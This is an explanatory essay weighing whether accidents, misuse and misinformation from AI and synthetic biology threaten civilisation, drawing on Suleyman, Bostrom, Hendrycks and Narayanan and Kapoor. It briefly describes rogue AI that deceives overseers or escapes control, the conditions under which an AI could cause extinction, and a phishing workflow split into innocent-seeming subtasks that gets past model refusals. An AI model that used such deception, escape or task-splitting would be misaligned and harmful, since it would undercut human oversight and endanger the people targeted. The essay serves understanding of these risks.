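# Catastrophic accidents, violence and misinformation from powerful AI: is it a threat to civilisation?

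## What the claim says and what "civilisational" means

Some writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), combined with synthetic biology, could bring down civilisation. They name three dangers: accidents with AI systems, violence by people or states using them, and false information on a large scale. In Porchlight Books' excerpt from *The Coming Wave* (2024), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar warn that the two technologies could let all kinds of hostile people cause catastrophe, and they doubt that containment is possible. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean keeping a technology under meaningful human control, including the power to limit or stop it.

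### The technologies

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around an LLM, that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents have improved quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote in February that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They still get some questions wrong that most people find easy, especially questions about pictures.

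Most of the strongest models run on their makers' computers, where the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run them, and the maker then has no control over how people use it. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts or whole organisms, partly from DNA that companies make to order. It is a standard example of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A method that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine, for instance, may also help somebody make a disease more harmful. LLMs are also dual use.

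### How bad is "civilisational"?

Much of the disagreement is about how large the harm would be, and writers use the words "catastrophe", "collapse" and "extinction" too loosely to make clear how much harm they mean. It helps to distinguish three thresholds.

The lowest level is a disaster, an event that kills many people or overwhelms a country's services, but from which society recovers. A "catastrophic incident" under US law can be just a disaster in this sense. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the statute as requiring extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", which could be a single region.

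The next level is a global catastrophe, which Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, define as the death of about a tenth of the world's population or, in the wording that ScienceAlert quotes, "a comparable impact". A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, use nearly the same threshold and point out that the present generation has never experienced such an event. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a far lower threshold proposed by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which counts any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. The two death tolls differ by a factor of about eighty, so an event can be a global catastrophe under one definition and fall well short under the other.

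The highest threshold is a collapse without recovery. Bostrom, the philosopher whose work started much of the academic research on the subject, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another philosopher, gives two examples in which people survive: an environment too damaged for them to rebuild, and a world locked under totalitarian rule. US law reserves the term for extinction, though RAND chose to consider well-being and the stability of institutions as well.

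A civilisational threat is a danger that could end or lastingly cripple organised society across much of the world, as opposed to a disaster from which it recovers. Extinction would qualify but is not required. The definition is awkward to apply because, as RAND also notes, it may be impossible to tell beforehand whether a given collapse would be permanent. A death toll alone does not settle the question, which also depends on how far society recovers afterwards.

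### Three pandemics as a test

The Black Death reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed between 30% and 50% of the people of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years, according to Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. The share of the world's population it killed is much less certain, because Jedwab and colleagues find the records for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Asia too thin for mortality estimates. HuffPost reported about one in six people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give 200 million dead and call that the equivalent of four billion today, which would be nearly half of humanity. Both figures are rough, but they are well above a tenth of the world's population.

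The first effects looked like collapse. Crops went unharvested and building stopped. Real wages in England fell by about 20% in two years. Mobs and town authorities blamed the Jews, and killed or expelled half of the Jewish communities in at least 363 European cities. Plague kept returning, and in many places the population continued to shrink until about 1450.

Governments kept functioning, however. The English crown capped wages in 1349, while the disease was still spreading through the country, and held wages to the cap for most of the following decade. By 1355 England and France were able to resume full-scale war. Jedwab and colleagues find that cities had on average regained their earlier size by 1500, but recovery varied widely: Winchester never recovered and Florence took centuries. Wages eventually rose, serfdom declined in Western Europe and states grew stronger. The Black Death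 was a global catastrophe on the stricter definition, but organised society survived it, even where the population took a century and a half to recover.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is harder to place, because historians disagree about the death toll by a factor of more than five. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces how the estimates grew from about 21.5 million in the 1920s to some 50 million in 2002, with an upper limit of 100 million. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2022), in *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920*, estimate 40 million deaths, or 2.1% of humanity. The Dutch research institute Nivel went back to mortality statistics from the period and, in *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018), estimated 17.5 million. It considers anything above 25 million unrealistic. The dispute matters less here because even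 the lowest estimate exceeds the threshold of 10 million deaths, while 100 million would have been about 5% of the people then alive, half the stricter threshold. The economic damage was serious but limited. Barro and colleagues attribute to the disease a 6% fall in economic output in the typical country. By the end of the 1920s the world had more people than before the outbreak.

COVID-19 was smaller still. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) from 2020 to 2023, or roughly 0.3% of humanity. Governments had reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths, so whether the pandemic passes the threshold of 10 million depends on which count is used. The pandemic reversed nearly a decade of gains in life expectancy. By 2023 women's life expectancy had returned to its 2019 level, but the figure for both sexes together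 was still slightly below it.

Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem that societies always recover. The Black Death killed people but left fields, animals and buildings intact, in a Europe where only about one person in ten lived in a town. A modern city depends on electricity, piped water and daily food deliveries, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a published scenario in which a pandemic brings down civilisation by interrupting them. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population and helped make the conquest possible, and the societies that had ruled there did not come back. That collapse was regional and took both disease and invasion, but it is a reason not to assume that other societies would recover as Europe did after 1350.

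### Misuse, accident and misinformation

Misuse is harm that a person or state causes on purpose with the help of AI. An accident is serious harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault in an AI system or in the organisation using it. By this definition, an AI agent that escapes its operators' control and does damage has caused an accident, even if it was pursuing its own goal, because no human intended the result. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks further, separating such "rogue AIs" from organisational failures like those behind the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. They also count competition as a separate cause, since companies and states in a race may take risks that none of them would take alone.

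Misinformation can result from either misuse or accident, because the word covers any false or misleading content, whoever produced it. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. A government that orders ten thousand fake news reports from an LLM is misusing it, but if a chatbot gives millions of people the same wrong medical advice, that is an accident. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division, with influence and manipulation under "malicious use" and unreliable output under "malfunctions". Misinformation still deserves separate treatment because it does harm through what people believe, so the relevant evidence comes from studies of persuasion and voting rather than from biology or engineering.

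Some cases are hard to classify as either accidents or violence. Suppose that a state laboratory uses AI to develop a germ as a weapon, and the germ escapes before anyone has decided to use it. This is not far-fetched, since 15 countries are known to have run biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, by the count of Hendrycks and colleagues. Nobody intended the release, but the germ existed only because somebody wanted to be able to infect people. The most workable rule is to classify a case by what people intended when the harm began, which makes this one an accident. That label does not determine the remedy, though. Better seals and stricter inspections might have prevented this escape, but an effective ban on the programme would have prevented it and also removed the threat of deliberate use.

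### Two claims that need different evidence

"AI is dangerous" and "AI threatens civilisation" are separate claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for the first as evidence for the second. Documented harm establishes that AI is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that people use it for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that groups associated with states use it in cyberattacks.

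The second claim needs much more support. Someone has to show how AI could lead to harm across much of the world, why societies would fail to recover, and that AI makes a difference. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why motive alone proves little. Its members wanted to bring about the end of the world, and in March 1995 they released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The attack fell far short of the cult's aim. Those who fear for civilisation are in effect saying that AI could give such a group the means to succeed. Only evidence about what AI would enable the group to do can support that claim.

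Sceptical evidence can also be about human extinction rather than a threat to civilisation. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a small team that studied whether AI could kill every human being, and he described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started from the hypothesis that no such scenario could be described. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, but engineered pandemics were a plausible threat. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it, hide its actions, and be able to keep operating without people. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

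These results are useful for assessing extinction but much less so for collapse, which the team deliberately set aside. Vermeer observes that a disease lethal to 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to continue the species. That would be too few to keep a single large country running. An AI would need to manage without people only because society would already have started to collapse by that stage.

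### Where the views divide

Suleyman and others who share his alarm hold that AI and synthetic biology are spreading faster than anyone can control them, and that a sudden catastrophe could follow. This view makes nonproliferation attractive, which means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a capability. A second group replies that the dangers are overstated, or that law, public health, security practice and ordinary regulation can keep disasters from threatening civilisation. Its members tend to put more trust in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover. A third view is that many smaller harms, each survivable, could gradually weaken institutions until they fail, without any single catastrophe.

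Much of the disagreement is about facts. AI may give would-be biological attackers real help, or a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, may still stop them. For cyberattacks and armed violence, the dispute is over the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. People also disagree about whether an accident in one AI system could spread into a catastrophe, whether AI-generated falsehoods change what people believe and do, and whether institutions are keeping pace. Better evidence could in principle settle all these questions, but it could not settle how much weight a society should give to an unlikely, possibly permanent catastrophe when other harms are already here.

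## The case that AI and synthetic biology threaten civilisation

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with Bhaskar and first published in 2023, is the fullest popular version of the alarmed view. The opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", and Suleyman, who narrates the book, holds both views.

Suleyman traces part of his worry to a university seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Coming Wave*, he writes that a professor, whom he does not name, showed how quickly the price of machines for making DNA was falling and said that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Others in the room replied that such diseases must be hard to create, or that somebody must have controls in place. Suleyman calls this reaction "pessimism aversion", a habit of rejecting conclusions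 because they are frightening, which he finds most common among secure and powerful people. He may be right about the psychology, but explaining people's motives does not answer the factual questions they raised.

### The argument step by step

Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful technologies spread. Almost every important invention becomes cheaper and easier to use, until people nearly everywhere have it.
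2. AI and synthetic biology have four features that make them harder to contain than earlier technologies: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.
3. National rivalry, profit and the culture of science push people to develop them, whatever regulators do.
4. The states that would have to contain them are already weak, and the technologies will weaken them further.
5. So unless somebody finds a way to contain these technologies, they will sooner or later lead to catastrophe.

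Suleyman bases the first premise on history. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world, according to Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, in a review of the book for the Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. One of Suleyman's examples of failed containment is the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict the printing press. He adds that inventors soon lose control over what others do with their work. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Likewise, the makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer.

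A 2017 Go match illustrates the third premise. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Suleyman calls this a "Sputnik moment" for the country. China soon announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Governments assume that their rivals are already racing, so they race too, and the assumption becomes true. Companies hope for a share of the $15.7 trillion that, by one forecast, AI will add to the world economy by 2030. Scientists win recognition by publishing openly. Suleyman also lists good motives, such as the wish to end food shortages and slow climate change, as well as inventors' egos, which he thinks people underrate.

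The fourth premise depends on what he calls the grand bargain. Citizens give the state a monopoly on force, and in return they expect it to keep order, provide services and limit harm from new technologies. He thinks that new forms of violence, a flood of misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents would make it harder for states to keep their side of the bargain, just when people needed them most.

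### Four features that resist control

Asymmetry means that a small group can do harm far out of proportion to its resources. Suleyman's example comes from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted cheap drones with small explosives and attacked a Russian armoured column on its way to Kyiv, destroying vehicles and a supply base. Defending against such weapons can cost far more than the weapons do. The United States and Israel have used missiles costing 3 million dollars each against cheap drones. Suleyman extends the idea to a single experiment that could start a pandemic.

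Suleyman uses "hyper-evolution" to mean that the fast improvement seen in software is spreading to physical things. survival8's *The Four Forces Making This Wave Different (Ch7)* (2026), a blog summary of the chapter, gives the example of biologists who design, simulate and revise their work in cycles much like a programmer's. Suleyman expects the next forty years to change the material world as much as the last forty changed the digital one. If he is right, regulators will have much less time to learn about each invention before the next arrives.

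Omni-use is his stronger version of dual use. It describes a technology with thousands of purposes, which is harder to restrict than one with a single civilian and a single military purpose. DeepMind's system Gato could already perform about 600 tasks. The same kind of AI that helps discover an antibiotic can identify a poison. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which researchers found that a system for designing medicines could propose 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. Proposing a molecule is a long way from making a weapon, but the case shows why it would be difficult to write a ban on only the harmful use.

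The last feature, autonomy, covers systems that act without waiting for a person's approval, as self-driving cars do, and whose reasoning even their makers cannot fully explain. Suleyman suggests that an AI that could repeatedly improve itself might eventually put humans in the position of gorillas, which are stronger than people but live in captivity because people are more intelligent. His argument does not depend on this happening soon, because he thinks the other three features already make containment difficult.

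### The dilemma and the ten steps

Suleyman sees three ways a society might respond, and expects each to end badly. If it lets the technologies spread, somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe. A frightened government might instead try to control them completely, which would mean watching everyone all the time. Or it could stop development, but he doubts that states and companies would agree to give up so much power and money, and he argues that societies without technological progress tend to become unstable and collapse. He calls the course between openness and total control the "narrow path", and it gets narrower as the technologies become cheaper and more powerful.

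His plan for staying on it has ten steps, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, list in their review for *Issues in Science and Technology*:

1. a programme of safety research on the scale of the Apollo moon landings;
2. audits to check that safety measures work;
3. delays, perhaps through export controls, to buy time;
4. critics who help to build the technology themselves;
5. companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit;
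6. governments that build technology and set standards;
7. international treaties, on the model of nuclear agreements;
8. a culture of safety among scientists and engineers;
9. popular movements in favour of containment;
10. coordination, so that the other nine reinforce one another.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom made an earlier, more abstract version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

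Bostrom illustrates a black ball by rewriting the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive and very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed students would have tried to guess why. In Bostrom's optimistic version, states might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and executed people on the spot for possession after a few cities were destroyed. In the other version, societies fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

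Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group within their borders from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The more destructive a single act would be, the harder it could be to carry out and still leave disaster nearly certain. The danger could also come from a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, or from a profitable process with ruinous side effects for the whole planet.

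Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. An event could meet this threshold without threatening civilisation, as the Black Death may have done.

Bostrom's hypothesis also has no date. Suleyman claims that AI and synthetic biology are becoming dangerous now, while Bostrom's hypothesis is only that some technology eventually would. He leaves even that open, though he thinks nobody should confidently reject it. He does name synthetic biology as a possible source of a black ball. The urn metaphor is partly misleading, because a ball's colour depends on what people have already drawn. A new virus, for example, is less dangerous to a society that can make a vaccine in weeks. Bostrom allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities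 can close as well as open, but it means that nobody can judge an invention's danger without knowing what defences exist against it.

His remedies raise Suleyman's dilemma again. General protection against black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government. Partial protection would be less drastic. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it.

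### Four sources of catastrophic risk

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) start from the causes of AI risk rather than from thought experiments. They classify these causes as deliberate, structural, accidental or internal to the AI itself, and propose remedies for each.

| Source of risk | How it could lead to catastrophe | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Hostile people use AI to create a pathogen, release uncontrolled AI agents, or run propaganda and surveillance | Stronger biosecurity, limits on access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
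| AI race | Companies and armed forces deploy unsafe systems, or hand decisions to them, for fear that rivals will do it first | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | A developer with poor safety habits leaks a model, loses it to thieves or suppresses its own staff's warnings | Internal and external audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
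| Rogue AIs | A system pursues a flawed goal to extremes, acquires new goals, seeks power or deceives its overseers | Research on how to keep AI controllable |

This scheme shows better than Suleyman's how catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it. One mechanism is unilateral action. If ten research groups could each publish a powerful biological model and nine think it too risky, the tenth can publish it anyway, so the least cautious group decides for everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a Soviet submarine that American forces attacked with depth charges in October 1962, while it was out of radio contact. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Like Bostrom, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that humanity has survived nuclear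 weapons mostly by luck.

On malicious use, they cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, which AI could multiply many times over. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a million would want to start a pandemic. The chance that at least one such person exists is about 3% among 30,000 capable people and about 95% among 3 million. This is the arithmetic behind the apocalyptic residual, and it explains why modest uplift for many people could matter more than large uplift for a few. But the calculation doesn't account for the chance that the person would fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did. It also assumes that AI can turn an untrained person into a capable one, which experiments would have to test.

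For all this, Hendrycks and colleagues call the risks "serious but not insurmountable", a more hopeful verdict than Suleyman's.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is partly true by definition. People call a technology "general-purpose" because it came into wide use, so a list of 24 such technologies could hardly include one that did not spread. The Ottoman case is better evidence, because a powerful state tried to hold back a technology and failed. The atomic bomb is evidence against the premise. More than eighty years after the first explosion, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit but puts more weight on the difficulty of obtaining the material. Suleyman's example of refrigerators also weakens his case to some extent, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases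 that were destroying the ozone layer, though those gases had substitutes and came from a fairly small number of factories.

AI models are easier to copy than either. Training a leading model still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which states can restrict, but comparable open-weight models follow within months and can't be recalled once released. Restricting chips may therefore delay the spread of a capability, but seems unlikely to prevent it for long.

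Mitcham and Fuchs say that historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. People choose whether to fund, buy, license or forbid a technology, and different countries choose differently, but the metaphor makes its spread sound inevitable. Suleyman could drop the metaphor with little loss, because his premise requires only that technologies become cheaper and easier to use. He himself writes that harmful failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" but depends on how people govern it.

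Later events have weakened his example of asymmetry. By April 2026 both sides in Ukraine were developing new weapons quickly, each was ahead in some areas, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a centralised Russian effort in which the state dominates development and production. The small teams of 2022 had found a real weakness in a conventional army, but a large state then learned to use the same kind of weapon on a larger scale. Some of those weapons also depended on services that could be cut off, and in February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of the Starlink satellite network on long-range drones. A disease multiplies without a factory or a satellite link, so the drone example is weak evidence about pandemics in either direction.

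The evidence for hyper-evolution looks stronger for AI than for synthetic biology. In 2023 Suleyman predicted that AI would reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. Given what AI agents can now do in programming and mathematics, he was closer to the truth than people who expected slow progress. He offers less support for his claims about synthetic biology, and Worley complains that much of the book lacks detailed discussion of it. This is a serious gap because his argument depends on both technologies.

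Omni-use and autonomy raise different problems. Electricity is as general as any technology, and governments regulate it by controlling particular uses, such as the wiring of houses. Banning an omni-use technology would mean giving up many benefits, but narrower controls are still possible. These controls depend on people deciding how the technology is used, and autonomous systems leave fewer of those decisions to people. We need evidence about accidents to judge how far this has already happened.

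Few reviewers dispute that the incentives are strong. Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), who reviewed the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, call Suleyman "spot on" about the containment problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state. They argue that competition between states follows from a way of organising the world that people are free to change, and that containment will have to be international, even if states lose some sovereignty. Suleyman includes treaties among his steps, and he could reply that only states can sign and enforce them. Both sides want cooperation that runs against the interests of the governments that would have to provide it.

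The premise about weak states is the least clear of the four. Suleyman expects the same technologies to break up power and to concentrate it, so that some groups live outside the state's reach while authoritarian governments grow stronger. Both could happen in different countries, or in the same country before and after a disaster, but a state too weak to control AI would struggle to use it to control everyone. The claim that states are weakening is therefore too general to support the argument, which depends on whether particular states can do particular jobs, such as detecting an outbreak or inspecting an AI company. The next section's case for existing institutions and resilience assumes that states can do these jobs.

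The final step, though, is the most doubtful. Worley thinks the book overstates the threat, because Suleyman concentrates on the worst outcomes and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. A review on the forum GreaterWrong finds Suleyman mostly vague about what failure would look like. When he does describe it, he often means an existential threat to nation-states or an upheaval in the geopolitical order. That would be terrible, but people lived in organised societies long before there were nation-states, and an upheaval can be much less severe than a permanent collapse.

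Suleyman also writes that each catastrophe may be unlikely, yet that catastrophe or dystopia will come sooner or later. Both can be true if small risks accumulate. For example, a hypothetical danger with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. But if societies learned enough to halve the yearly risk every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. Suleyman's claim therefore depends on the yearly risk staying level or rising as the technologies spread, while Worley's gradual adaptation is a reason to expect it to fall. The general features in Suleyman's book don't show which will happen.

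The reviewers are harshest about the ten steps. Mitcham and Fuchs call many of them naive. They say AI safety is more like raising people out of poverty than putting a man on the moon, a contrast they borrow from the economist Richard Nelson. They accept that European and American efforts to regulate AI carry out some of what Suleyman wants from governments, but doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous work everywhere. Worley calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable". These criticisms may well be correct, but they don't show that the danger is small. If containment is as hard as Mitcham and Fuchs think, the plan in Suleyman's last chapter fails, which would make his opening chapter right.

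### Suleyman's later warnings and his own interest

Suleyman is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, and in November 2025 set up a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A narrow medical system is probably easier to control than a general one. But Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster, in which case Microsoft's restraint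 would not remove the danger from its competitors.

In 2026 Suleyman shifted his focus further from misuse towards AI as an independent power. He warned in September that a system that could set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new "silicon species", according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026). He was criticising Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports that Suleyman objects to Anthropic training Claude to expect that it may be conscious. He holds that AI systems are not conscious, and that one which believed its welfare and rights were under attack could become impossible to control. The second claim does not depend on the first, and researchers could test it by training otherwise similar models with and without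 such ideas and comparing their behaviour. In December, Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reported that Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

Suleyman has an obvious interest in all this, and he admits in the book that he is biased about whether AI matters. A warning that AI could overturn the world order also advertises how powerful AI is, and restrictions on who may build it could protect large companies from new competitors. Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft invests in Anthropic and buys its models, and in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for them.

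That is a good reason to discount claims that rest on his word, such as the story of the unnamed professor or his sense of how fast the field is moving, but a poor reason to reject the argument. Anyone can check its premises, and Bostrom reached its general form as an Oxford philosopher. Suleyman's interests are also mixed, since slower development and compulsory audits would cost Microsoft money. His career is modest evidence for his third premise. Two years after publishing a book about the incentives that drive people to build dangerous technology, he was leading what Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) called an effort to catch up in the race.

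## The case that existing institutions can manage the risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known alternative to the alarmed view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but they think people can control it with methods that worked for earlier technologies, without a scientific breakthrough or drastic laws. The word "normal" caused some confusion, and in September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

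Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades too, and they think market pressure and safety regulation can deal with most accidents along the way.

Slow adoption does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on whether societies build enough resilience. Many readers have accepted their economics but rejected their view of safety, and the two positions are compatible.

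### Why they look for defences outside the model

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think such refusals will always be unreliable, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to get somebody's password. An attacker targeting employees of a large company has an AI scan their social media profiles for personal information, and picks out those who have posted a lot about themselves. The AI then writes each of them a personal message. If someone falls for it, the attacker uses the stolen password to get into the account. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to accept for using a stolen password, but a recruiter or a salesperson might well ask for the others. The harm comes from combining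 them, and only the attacker's program contains the whole plan. A model has to write persuasive emails to be useful for marketing, so it will sometimes help a thief.

Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, so that it could judge what the user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate the security principle of "least privilege", under which each person or program gets access only to what it needs. It would also create a new collection of private data that could be stolen.

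Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points where an attack has to reach its victim. Against phishing, these are email filters, browsers that block fake websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Security engineers developed these defences against human criminals, and they work in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent points are the purchase of materials and the screening of orders. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse harmful requests, since it slows down casual offenders.

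Phishing is a favourable example for the case for downstream defences because a phishing email can look just like an honest one. But very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus deadlier, and a company could ask those few to prove who they are. A company that runs its own model can also follow an account's behaviour over weeks, rather than judging each request alone. Nobody can do this with open-weight models, so the case for downstream defences is much stronger for them.

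### Giving defenders the same tools

Defenders can use AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unexpected input until something breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of computer security. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI companies made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool and determined attackers would train their own models. They make the same case for AI that screens DNA orders or detects coordinated propaganda.

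Fuzzing may be a weaker precedent than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, in an episode with the security researcher known as lcamtuf, called LLMs "a very fundamental shift" and declined to argue that they are the same as fuzzing. A fuzzer typically reports that a program has crashed, and a skilled person still has to work out why and whether it matters. An AI agent can do much of that work, even for people who lack the skill. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that LLMs are a real improvement, but think the security field can probably adapt to them because it has already adapted to one superhuman tool.

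In spring 2026 Anthropic put the idea of arming defenders into practice. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general release and gave a limited version to about 40 technology companies, according to KQED, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. The effort, called Project Glasswing, also included large financial firms, according to WashU (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor call such programmes important but insufficient. Glasswing also complicates their position, because it helped defenders partly by temporarily withholding the model from everyone else.

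### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument centres on the choice between nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation covers export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight ones. They think it would fail in practice because many organisations already know how to build capable models, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Governments would have to monitor more and more people to get the same effect.

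Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting the technology to a small group of companies would be fragile, because a single theft or leak could undo years of restriction. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when malicious programs called worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows.

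Resilience spreads the defences across society. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word broadly, so that it also covers reducing the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a model, leads to harm. They propose early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press, all of which would help under almost any view of AI. Some of their other proposals are riskier. They want more competition between AI companies, including through open-weight models, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

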